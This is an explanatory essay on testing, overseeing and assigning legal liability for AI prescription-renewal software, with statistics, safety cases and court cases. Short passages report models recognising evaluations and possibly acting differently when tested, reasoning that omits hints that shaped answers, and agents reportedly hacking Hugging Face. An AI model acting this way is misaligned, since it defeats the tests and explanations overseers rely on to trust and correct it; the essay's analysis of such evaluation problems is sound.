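Software with a high error rate can still have a perfect record on a small number of cases. If it makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it handles *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find a 95% upper bound on the error rate by setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p*. Any higher error rate would produce a perfect record less than one time in 20. When errors are rare, this bound is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

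Doctronic's physicians review 250 renewals in each drug group before sending them. If they found no serious errors in a group's 250 renewals, the upper bound on its serious error rate would be about 1.2%. The table shows what that rate would mean for a service that handles 100,000 renewals a year.

| Cases checked without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors a year at that rate |
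|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | About 1,200 |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | About 130 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10 |

It takes about 30,000 cases without a serious error to show that the rate of such errors is below one in 10,000. One serious error would raise the number of cases needed to about 47,000. Doctronic received about 257 requests a month through September, and at that pace 30,000 cases would take nearly ten years. The imagined service would reach 30,000 in four months if physicians checked every renewal, or in three years if they checked one in ten.

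These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be much lower. But the test does not reliably distinguish safe software from unsafe software. Software that makes one serious error in 1,000 cases would get through 250 cases without a serious error about 78% of the time, and software with five times that error rate would do so about 29% of the time.

Pass marks for agreement have a similar weakness. Nolla's software must match its physicians at least 95% of the time. If it matches them in 95 of the first 100 cases, its true rate could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%. Software with a true rate of 93% would still pass about 29% of the time.

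The cases that matter most may also be the rarest, so a random sample can miss them. In the earlier example, the imagined service made 80 of its 100 mistakes among 1,000 patients with kidney disease. A random sample of 250 renewals would include two or three of those patients on average, and about 82% of such samples would contain none of the 80 mistakes. If the physicians instead reviewed 250 renewals for patients with kidney disease, they would expect to find about 20 mistakes.

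*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* used 213 prescriptions, of which only five involved therapeutic duplication, where a patient gets two drugs that do the same job. The paper treats its findings about those five as exploratory. Software that caught all five might still miss nearly half of such cases in general. Because a sample may contain so few examples of a rare danger, a deployer who wants to assess how software handles that danger has to find more examples or invent some.

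### When test results do not carry over

All of these calculations assume that future cases will resemble the tested ones. That assumption failed badly for a tool that the records company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and reported in 2021 that it had missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. The tool scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, while the company had reported scores of at least 0.76. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, an editorial on AI and pharmacy, recommends that hospitals validate prescribing systems locally, which would have caught the sepsis tool's poor performance.

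The patients may also change while the software stays the same. People who try a $4 online renewal in its first months might be younger or more comfortable with forms than those who come later. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in May that it could not yet judge the pilot's safety with confidence, partly because nobody knew how the patients who chose it differed from everyone else.

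Sometimes the software changes instead. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many referrals too cautious. This may be sensible, but the 91% agreement rate doesn't measure how the software handles cases that it used to refer and would now approve. Mello warned that once a customer has adopted a tool, vendors can often change it with less scrutiny than it got at first, TechTarget reported. To deal with this, a deployer can keep a fixed set of difficult cases and rerun them after every update.

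Errors that many cases share make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose that 250 test renewals come from 25 clinics, ten from each, and the software fails only when it can't read a clinic's record format. Then the testers have tried only 25 formats. If none fails, the upper bound is about 11% of formats, compared with the 1.2% that 250 independent cases would give.

Test results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. People scored 0.92. A model that suspects a test may not behave differently, but if it does, a good result shows only how it behaves when it thinks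 it is being tested.

A prescription-renewal system probably has less opportunity than a general-purpose agent to behave differently when tested, because real and invented requests for a blood-pressure tablet look much alike. Testers can make the two even harder to tell apart by mixing invented patients into the ordinary queue. They can also review real renewals that the software processed without any sign that they would be checked.

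### Comparing the system with people

Perhaps a prescription renewal system does not need to be nearly perfect if the people it replaces are careless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made a similar argument when it considered whether to require access to each patient's full health record. It noted that in many clinics a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill without hearing from the prescriber. Requiring the full record would hold Doctronic to a standard that several ordinary ways of getting a refill don't meet.

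The office recognized the weakness in its comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her, but software that asks questions by text can do neither. Doctronic's customers are also patients with long-term conditions, for whom old test results matter most.

Some patients would otherwise get no renewal. The office cites one estimate that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Researchers have linked failure to take prescribed medicine to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributed about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription. If that is even roughly right, refusing to use an imperfect system could lead to deaths. But in the spring the office had no robust evidence that Doctronic's patients were taking their medicine more regularly. Counting refills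 would not provide that evidence, because people can collect tablets without taking them.

The comparison also needs an error rate for people, and the office admitted that good national data on how carefully clinicians review refills are scarce. A trial could measure both error rates by randomly assigning patients to the software or to ordinary care. Suppose physicians make 3 serious mistakes in 1,000 renewals and the software makes 1. A trial would need about 7,800 renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large hospital group could run a trial of that size, but someone would have to follow up with the patients, because reviewing the paperwork would miss the same mistakes in both groups.

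### Reasons, records and outside review

Judges often have to supervise people who know far more than they do. A judge can't work out what level of a chemical is safe in drinking water, but can still overturn an environmental agency's decision about it. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that people could supervise AI systems in a similar way. He writes about using AI to help govern AI, for instance by proposing when a developer must run a full risk assessment, but the method could apply to other expert decisions.

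Administrative law, which governs public agencies, deals with two problems that also arise with AI. An agency knows more than the legislature that created it, and it may drift from its assigned purpose. In the United States, Congress must therefore give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must say so very clearly if it wants to delegate a question of major importance. The agency must then consider the whole record of evidence and give its true reasons, and it can't invent better ones after someone sues.

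Under "hard look" review, a judge checks whether the agency considered the evidence and the obvious alternatives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), US regulators had dropped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. They argued that carmakers would install belts that people would detach. The Supreme Court rejected the decision without needing to know how many lives airbags would save, because the regulators had not explained why they didn't just require airbags.

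A hard look can also find problems in Utah's reasoning. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended against making the full health record compulsory, partly because Doctronic's list already excluded drugs that needed routine laboratory monitoring. Later in the same memorandum, it proposed that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill. A reader does not need to know how the software works to see that these two passages are hard to reconcile. The office might reply that the new test would fix the problem, but a reviewing judge would require it to give that explanation.

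Caputo also wants the public to take part, because people outside an agency may know things that its experts don't. Utah's experience supports him. Clinical experts reviewed Doctronic's drug list before launch and had several drugs removed, but they left flecainide on it. The office proposed removing flecainide after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns in public.

The requirement to give true reasons is harder to apply to software. A language model can write a sensible explanation for any renewal, but the explanation may leave out what influenced the decision. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by including hints about the answer in questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. Newer models may disclose such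 influences more often, but a deployer would have to test that.

Caputo is more hopeful, suggesting that interpretability tools and monitoring of models' written reasoning could eventually give people a better view of an AI system's reasons than they have of a human agency's. For now, a reviewer can learn more from records that the model did not write. A log can show that the software never requested a kidney result, whatever explanation it gives. Such an omission is good evidence of a careless process, but a system can request every relevant result and still misjudge them, so somebody also has to keep counting the errors.

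### Safety cases and model-risk rules

Engineers in dangerous industries combine these different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms write safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Health service standards in England also require them from both the makers of health software and the organisations that use it.

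The writer starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims, each specific enough to support with evidence. For the imagined service, the main claim might be that the software can safely renew prescriptions for listed drugs, at the same dose, for stable adults in one state. The table gives some of the smaller claims.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The software never renews when a kidney result is missing | A fixed block in the code, tested on 5,000 records with the result removed | Some clinics enter a zero when they have no result |
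| Its renewals are rarely wrong | 30,000 checked cases without a serious error | The developer has since updated the model |
| Physicians catch most of the remaining errors | Deliberate errors placed in the review queue | The physicians knew about the exercise |
| The company soon learns of any harm | Calls to a random sample of patients | The sickest patients don't answer |

The last column is the most useful because it makes people look for evidence against their own claims. It also shows which evidence has to be replaced when something changes. For example, an update to the model would undermine the second claim, but a fixed block in the code would work as well as before.

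Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the method to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They describe four arguments a developer might make: that a system is too weak to cause a disaster, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. The first argument applies to fewer systems as models improve. The second suits an opaque system best, since a block on dose changes works even if no one understands why the software tried to change the dose.

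A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. A company writing a safety case for a product it wants to sell has an even stronger reason to assume the product is safe.

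In 2011, two US banking regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, tried to guard against this by issuing guidance on models. They told banks to keep a list of their models and, for each one, to examine whether the design made sense, monitor whether the model kept working as conditions changed, and compare its predictions with what happened. They also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who are independent of the model's builders, understand the model, and have enough influence to get it changed. Banks had to check models they bought from vendors too.

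A hospital could borrow most of this. It could monitor a renewal system and compare the system's decisions with what later happened to patients, even if the vendor kept secret how it worked. Examining the design would be much harder if even the developer didn't understand the system. The hospital would also need someone with the authority to order its chief executive to switch the system off.

Influence may be the hardest part to arrange. In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for measuring the risk of a large set of trades. The traders who wanted the model had pressed for quick approval, and the bank's own reviewers approved it although it ran partly on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. A formula that anyone could have read divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The bank lost about $6.2 billion on the trades.

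In April 2026 US banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a more flexible version that does not cover generative AI or AI agents, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. A bank can still apply the old checks to them, but it has to decide for itself how much checking is enough.

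## Finding out who pays under existing law

Even a well-tested service will sometimes get a decision wrong, and anyone injured then has to find someone who legally owes them money. Suppose a clinic group runs the imagined renewal service. It bought the software from a health-technology firm, which built it on a language model from a large AI company. The group issues every renewal under its medical director's name.

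A woman who takes the blood thinner rivaroxaban asks the software for a refill. When it asks about side effects, she types that her stools have been very dark lately, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The software records "no side effects" and renews the drug for 90 days. Ten days later she collapses from blood loss. Her hospital bills and lost wages come to $200,000.

### The four possible defendants

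In the United States she could sue the medical director, the clinic group, the software firm and the AI company, mostly for negligence or product liability. For negligence, she would have to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby injured her, as Keith explained in *Panel* (2026), a report on a discussion among legal experts. For product liability, she would have to prove that the software was a product and that it was defective or came with inadequate warnings. She would have to show that each of these points is more likely true than not.

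| Defendant | What she has to prove | How opacity makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Medical director (clinician) | He owed her a doctor's duty of care, and a competent physician would have prevented the renewal | He can argue that nobody could have foreseen this mistake |
| Clinic group (deployer) | It was careless in choosing, limiting or monitoring the software, or it employed someone who was careless | Its monitoring may have shown a low error rate and no sign of this weakness |
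| Software firm (developer) | The software was defective, usually because a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury | Nobody can work out on paper what a different design would have done |
| AI company (model supplier) | The model itself was defective, or the company helped to fit it into the renewal software | The mistake may come from the model, from the firm's instructions or from the two together |

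The director never saw the renewal. If he had approved it with her answer on his screen, another physician could testify that he should have stopped it. Courts usually require a doctor-patient relationship before a doctor owes a patient a duty of care, and it is unclear whether putting his name on an automated refill creates one. She may have a better case if she argues that he was careless in approving the software's protocol.

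The clinic group has more money, but the patient may find it hard to sue. If a nurse had read the same words and ticked "no side effects", the nurse would probably have been negligent, and the group would have had to pay under vicarious liability even if it had trained and supervised the nurse perfectly. Software can't be negligent, because it owes nobody a duty of care. When software makes the same mistake, the patient has to show that the group itself was careless, for example by ignoring complaints from pharmacists. Replacing the nurse with software may therefore have weakened patients' claims against the group.

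Courts could close this gap without a new statute. They already treat some duties as non-delegable, so an organisation can hire someone else to do the work but still has to pay if that person does it carelessly. A court could decide that a clinic's duty to check for side effects works the same way and hold the software to the standard of a careful nurse, but the patient's lawyer can't count on that until courts have done so.

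Her claim against the software firm first requires the court to accept that software is a product, which US courts have not settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. The company argued that its chatbot was a service. The judge let the product claims go ahead because they concerned features such as the lack of age checks rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed, according to *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* (Moody's). The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

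*Garcia* suggests a way around part of the opacity problem. The patient can argue that the firm should have added a simple rule that sends any mention of dark stools to a physician, without having to explain why the language model misread "very dark". Everyone can understand that rule, and an expert can test whether it would have caught her answer.

The AI company has the least direct connection to the patient. US law generally doesn't hold the supplier of a sound component responsible for someone else's badly designed product, and the company could argue that it sold a general-purpose model and never advised anyone to prescribe with it. That defence is much weaker when the company deals with the public directly.

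In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Seattle woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping her anti-seizure drug over about 25 days (City News Service, *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*). OpenAI has called the case heartbreaking and says ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. No court has ruled on the claims.

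*OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (Mint, 2026) reports that the New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages, so her parents have unusually good evidence of what the software told her. The parents still have to prove that the advice caused her death. The medical examiner attributed it to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also kill patients who take their full dose of medication. However, a test found only about a fifth of the lowest usual level of the drug in her blood.

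The parents also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, but not having a licence doesn't necessarily prove negligence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient said that a chiropractor's treatment had paralysed her. New York's highest court held that his lack of a medical licence was not evidence that he had treated her carelessly. The state legislature later changed that rule, and practising medicine without authority is now evidence of negligence in New York.

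### When nobody can say what caused the mistake

Lawyers have dealt with complicated software before. In *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), the driver of a Camry said the car had accelerated by itself, causing a crash that killed her passenger. The plaintiffs' experts spent months in a secure room reading Toyota's source code. They showed that a small memory error could stop the part of the program that controlled the throttle. They couldn't prove this had happened in the crash, but an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable.

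An expert who read every number inside a language model would not find a faulty line of code, because the model's behavior isn't written in lines of code. A court can order a company to hand over its records, but nobody at the company or elsewhere has an explanation to give the court.

Without an explanation, the patient may be unable to show that carelessness caused her injury, even if she can prove that the firm was careless. Suppose the renewal software makes 100 mistakes a year and each one injures a patient. A careful firm would have tested it better and cut the number to 80. The firm's carelessness causes 20 injuries a year, but if nobody can tell which 20, each patient can show only a 20% chance that carelessness caused hers. That falls short of "more likely than not", so all 100 could lose.

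If a careful firm would have made only 40 mistakes, the chance would be 60% and all 100 patients could win, including the 40 who would have been injured anyway. Courts have faced the same problem with drugs and toxic chemicals, and some have asked for evidence that the substance at least doubled the risk. Many states allow a patient to collect damages for a "lost chance" when a doctor's delay reduced her odds of recovery. If a court applied that idea to the first example, each patient might receive compensation for 20% of her losses.

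Experiments could sometimes identify the cause without anyone needing to understand the model's internal workings. An expert might run the woman's request through the saved software 1,000 times. If the software missed the warning sign 900 times, but only 10 times after the expert added an instruction that other firms routinely use, that would be strong evidence that the missing instruction caused her injury.

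The expert would need the same version of the model, the firm's instructions and the woman's exact words. Companies hold most of this evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter AI regulation, has drafted a law for US states that describes frontier developers' access to design choices, training data and test results as "functionally exclusive". Companies also retire models quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in the Wan case, from the consumer version of ChatGPT on February 13, a day or so after Wan died, so her parents' lawyers can't repeat her questions in the app.

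Experts also cost money. A $200,000 claim might not be worth bringing if the experiments and testimony cost $150,000, and it would make no sense for a patient who lost $5,000 to sue.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Proof is much easier when the wrong answer is itself the harm. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

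Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. According to the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly told him something untrue, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on what it told him. Air Canada replied that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

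The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", in a passage that Kelvin Low singled out in a 2024 email discussion of the case. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. In February 2024 it awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the two fares, as Mondaq reported. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. When a customer can show the wrong output, a company that can't or won't explain its system may be worse off than the customer.

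The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the patient with the blood thinner has a harder case because she must also show that a proper check would have prevented her bleed. But the ruling does support treating "no side effects" as the clinic group's own statement. California has since adopted a similar principle by statute. As of January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue there that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the injury.

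### A hiring vendor as the employer's agent

Moffatt sued the company whose website he used, but a person turned down by software may not know which company built it or made the decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's screening software. Every company rejected him, often within minutes, according to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

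US employment law mostly regulates employers, and Workday had never considered employing Mobley itself. But the main discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and in July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on that basis. According to the law firm Akin's summary of the ruling, the judge found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional functions of rejecting candidates and moving them forward. Under the *Restatement*, a company that runs a computer program can be an agent, although the program itself can't. If the theory holds, a vendor takes on part of an employer's liability along with the authority it accepts.

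Mobley's main claims also avoid much of the problem of opacity because they allege disparate impact, which means that a practice rejects members of a protected group at a higher rate without a good enough reason. If the software advanced 30% of applicants under 40 and 15% of equally qualified older ones, a court could infer that something was wrong without knowing how the model ranked anyone. Mobley still needs the data, and the court has ordered Workday to hand over its customer list, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*.

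In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age-discrimination claim. By early July 2026 she had largely denied Workday's latest request to dismiss parts of the case (Fellows, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, 2026). Lawyers at Duane Morris describe that ruling as mainly procedural. Workday denies discriminating, and no court has found that it did.

It isn't clear how far the theory would apply outside hiring. The patient's claim against the software firm would rest on negligence or product liability, and no statute in either area treats a clinic's vendor as the clinic. Still, a court that finds a vendor responsible for screening applicants may be skeptical of a vendor that screens patients and says it only supplies tools.

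### Dividing fault between a driver and Tesla

A machine's maker and its user are often both at fault. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

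McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, so Tesla argued that he alone was responsible. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that the name misled people about what the system could do. In August 2025, a Miami jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation for the losses | About $129 million |
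| McGee's 67% share | About $86 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | About $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total Tesla was ordered to pay | About $243 million |

Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had settled separately before the trial, and Tesla did not have to cover his share. When each party owes only its own percentage, an injured person can win in court and still not collect most of the money if the party with the largest share cannot pay.

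The case also shows how much can depend on one file. The Washington Post reported that Tesla had told the plaintiffs it couldn't find some of the car's data from around the crash. Their specialist then recovered it from a chip in the car. Tesla said it had not deliberately hidden anything. A patient using a renewal service could not recover records this way, because they are on the company's servers and she never has the equipment.

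Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The Chamber supports Tesla and argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

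If the verdict survives, a maker won't be able to escape liability just by telling a person to stay in charge. That would help a patient whose clinic had its director sign renewals he never read. But the jury still put two-thirds of the blame on the driver, even though Tesla controlled the system and had sold it under the name Autopilot.

### The EU's new rules of proof

These cases reached the companies, but they did little to help someone who can't show why an opaque system went wrong. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, addresses that problem. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under rules from 1985, although a substantial software update can make one count as a new product.

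The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability is strict, so an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. She has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it.

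Suppose the health-technology firm launches its renewal software in France in 2027 and the same accident happens there. The directive would help the patient in several steps:

1. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the firm does not disclose it, the court must presume that the software was defective.
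3. If she shows that the software was defective and that her injury is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it.
4. If she has the evidence but the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it.

One example of such difficulty in the directive's preamble is a claimant having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The firm can try to rebut each presumption. It can also try to show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence.

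In the earlier example, a better-tested system would have protected 20 of the 100 injured patients. If a French court found the software defective because it often missed side effects, the court could presume that the defect caused each patient's injury. The firm might reply that 80 of the 100 would have been injured anyway, and courts will have to decide whether such a statistic is enough to rebut the presumption. If it is, the directive would mainly help people who lack information, and would do less for people when nobody can tell whether the defect caused their injury.

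The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help a job applicant whom software had wrongly rejected. It applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain. A French clinic that merely used the software would usually face a claim only under national rules, which often require proof of fault.

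The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022 to fill this gap. The AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems in fault-based claims. If a claimant proved that a company had broken certain duties, a court could also have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient in Europe may therefore have a much easier case against the company that made the software than against the clinic that chose to use it on her.

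### Naming who answers before a car drives itself

Under all these rules, the injured person starts looking for a defendant after the harm. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles much of the question of who is responsible beforehand. The government may authorise a car to drive itself only if the car can do so safely and legally and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. This company, which the act calls the authorised self-driving entity, must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of doing the job.

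The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, she commits no offence. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and she must take over if the car gives her proper warning. Once the warning period ends, she is responsible for the driving again, even if she is still watching a film.

Criminal immunity for the user would be bad for an injured pedestrian if it left nobody to pay compensation. A separate law from 2018 addresses this. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The victim has to show that the car was driving itself and caused the accident, but not that its software was defective. The insurer handles that difficult technical question, with the help of lawyers, experts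 and experience of many similar crashes.

The British arrangement joins authority to liability. A car gets permission to drive only when a company accepts responsibility for its driving, and because the user no longer makes the decisions, she is no longer legally responsible for them. Utah joined the two only in part. It protected Doctronic's named prescribers from discipline for lending their names and left patients free to sue, but its contract does not name anyone who must answer for a wrong renewal.

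The act also makes it easier to investigate the company, though not the model. Regulators can demand information and fine the responsible entity. Withholding safety information or giving false information about safety can be a crime for both the company and its senior managers, with heavier penalties if someone dies as a result.

This approach would be harder to apply to prescribing. A car crash happens at a particular time and place, and everyone knows roughly what a careful driver would have done. A patient who stays on the wrong drug for a year may never realise that anything went wrong. The British system is also unproven. Parliament passed the act in May 2024, but the government aims to have it fully in effect only in the second half of 2027. It plans to run a permit scheme for pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

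### Proposals in the US Congress

The Trump administration prefers existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that it would work better, as Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). Courts can adapt old principles to accidents that no legislator foresaw, and *Moffatt* and *Mobley* suggest that they will. But Eastland notes that few precedents establish who must pay when an agent causes harm or how careful its developer has to be. Courts are also slow to set precedents. Mobley sued in 2023 and has had no trial, and the Tesla appeal concerns a crash from 2019.

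Several members of Congress think this leaves too much uncertain. Existing hacking laws generally require intent, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing, as the law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). On October 1, 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

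Hawley argues that companies will have every incentive to make agents safe if they have to pay for the damage, and Murphy wants executives to face prison. Speakers on the panel that Keith covered warned against assuming that a developer had a criminal state of mind just because its agent did something unlawful. The bill's "reason to know" test comes close to punishing carelessness, which criminal law rarely does. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, arguing that it could hold back American technology. The bill would not help the patient with the blood thinner, because misreading her answer was not hacking.

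The draft SAFE AI Act goes further and would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They call the liability regime ambitious and the bill the strongest of the frontier AI bills now before Congress, but they criticise the 18-month wait before most of its measures would start. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican and one of the bill's three sponsors, said that companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*.

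The phrase "third parties" may exclude the patient, because she chose to use the service. A stranger whose bank account an agent emptied would fit better. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act also focuses on third parties and would make it easier for them to sue developers, as Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

The AI LEAD Act, an older bill that Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would help her more because it would make AI systems products under federal law. She could then ask a court to infer from circumstantial evidence that the system was defective if harm like hers ordinarily results from a defect, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. The clinic group could often get dismissed from the case if the software firm that developed the system was available and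 solvent, so she would depend heavily on winning against that firm.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from many lawsuits over AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers publish details of how they built and tested their models. The professional would remain responsible for using the tool well. That may be fair to a physician who reads each output and knows the tool's weaknesses, but the medical director in this example never saw the patient's answer.

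## Making liability count through incentives, contracts and insurance

The bills before Congress would change who pays when an AI system injures someone, and could also affect how many people get hurt. But liability gives a company too little reason to prevent mistakes if few injured people collect damages or if the company has little to lose.

### When prevention pays for itself

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He compared the burden of keeping someone aboard (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). Under his formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

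Suppose a weaker version of the imagined renewal service gets 0.2% of its 100,000 yearly decisions wrong, and each mistake costs a patient $50,000. Those 200 mistakes do $10 million of harm a year. Extra checks costing $2 million a year would cut the error rate to 0.05%, or 50 mistakes, and prevent $7.5 million of harm. Hand's formula favours the checks because they cost less than the harm they prevent.

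The company may still skip the checks, because it counts only the harm it has to pay for. If it had to pay for every mistake, the checks would save it $7.5 million. If it had to pay for only one mistake in five, they would save it $1.5 million, and it would be $500,000 better off without them. The company breaks even on the $2 million cost of the checks when it pays for about 27% of mistakes (2 ÷ 7.5).

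The real rate may be lower than one in five. In 1991 A. Russell Localio and colleagues compared New York hospital records with malpractice claims and estimated that about 1.5% of negligent injuries led to a claim. At that rate, the checks would save the company about $112,000 a year.

Courts can make up some of the difference by raising damages. If one injured patient in five collects, awarding those who do five times their losses would make the company pay for the full $10 million of harm. But a court rarely knows what share of patients collect. If half did, the company would pay $25 million under the same multiplier.

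Companies also have reasons other than lawsuits to be careful. Utah can end a pilot, for example, and customers may leave after bad press. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a review of the economic research, reports that companies tend to take too little care when buyers can't see how safe a product is. A patient who has renewed one prescription can't tell whether the error rate is 0.2% or 0.05%.

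### How negligence and strict liability change the sum

The table shows what the company would pay in total each year, including the cost of the checks.

| Rule and share of mistakes that lead to payment | With the checks | Without the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every mistake | $4.5 million | $10 million |
| Strict liability, one mistake in five | $2.5 million | $2 million |
| Negligence, every mistake | $2 million | $10 million |
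| Negligence, one mistake in five | $2 million | $2 million |

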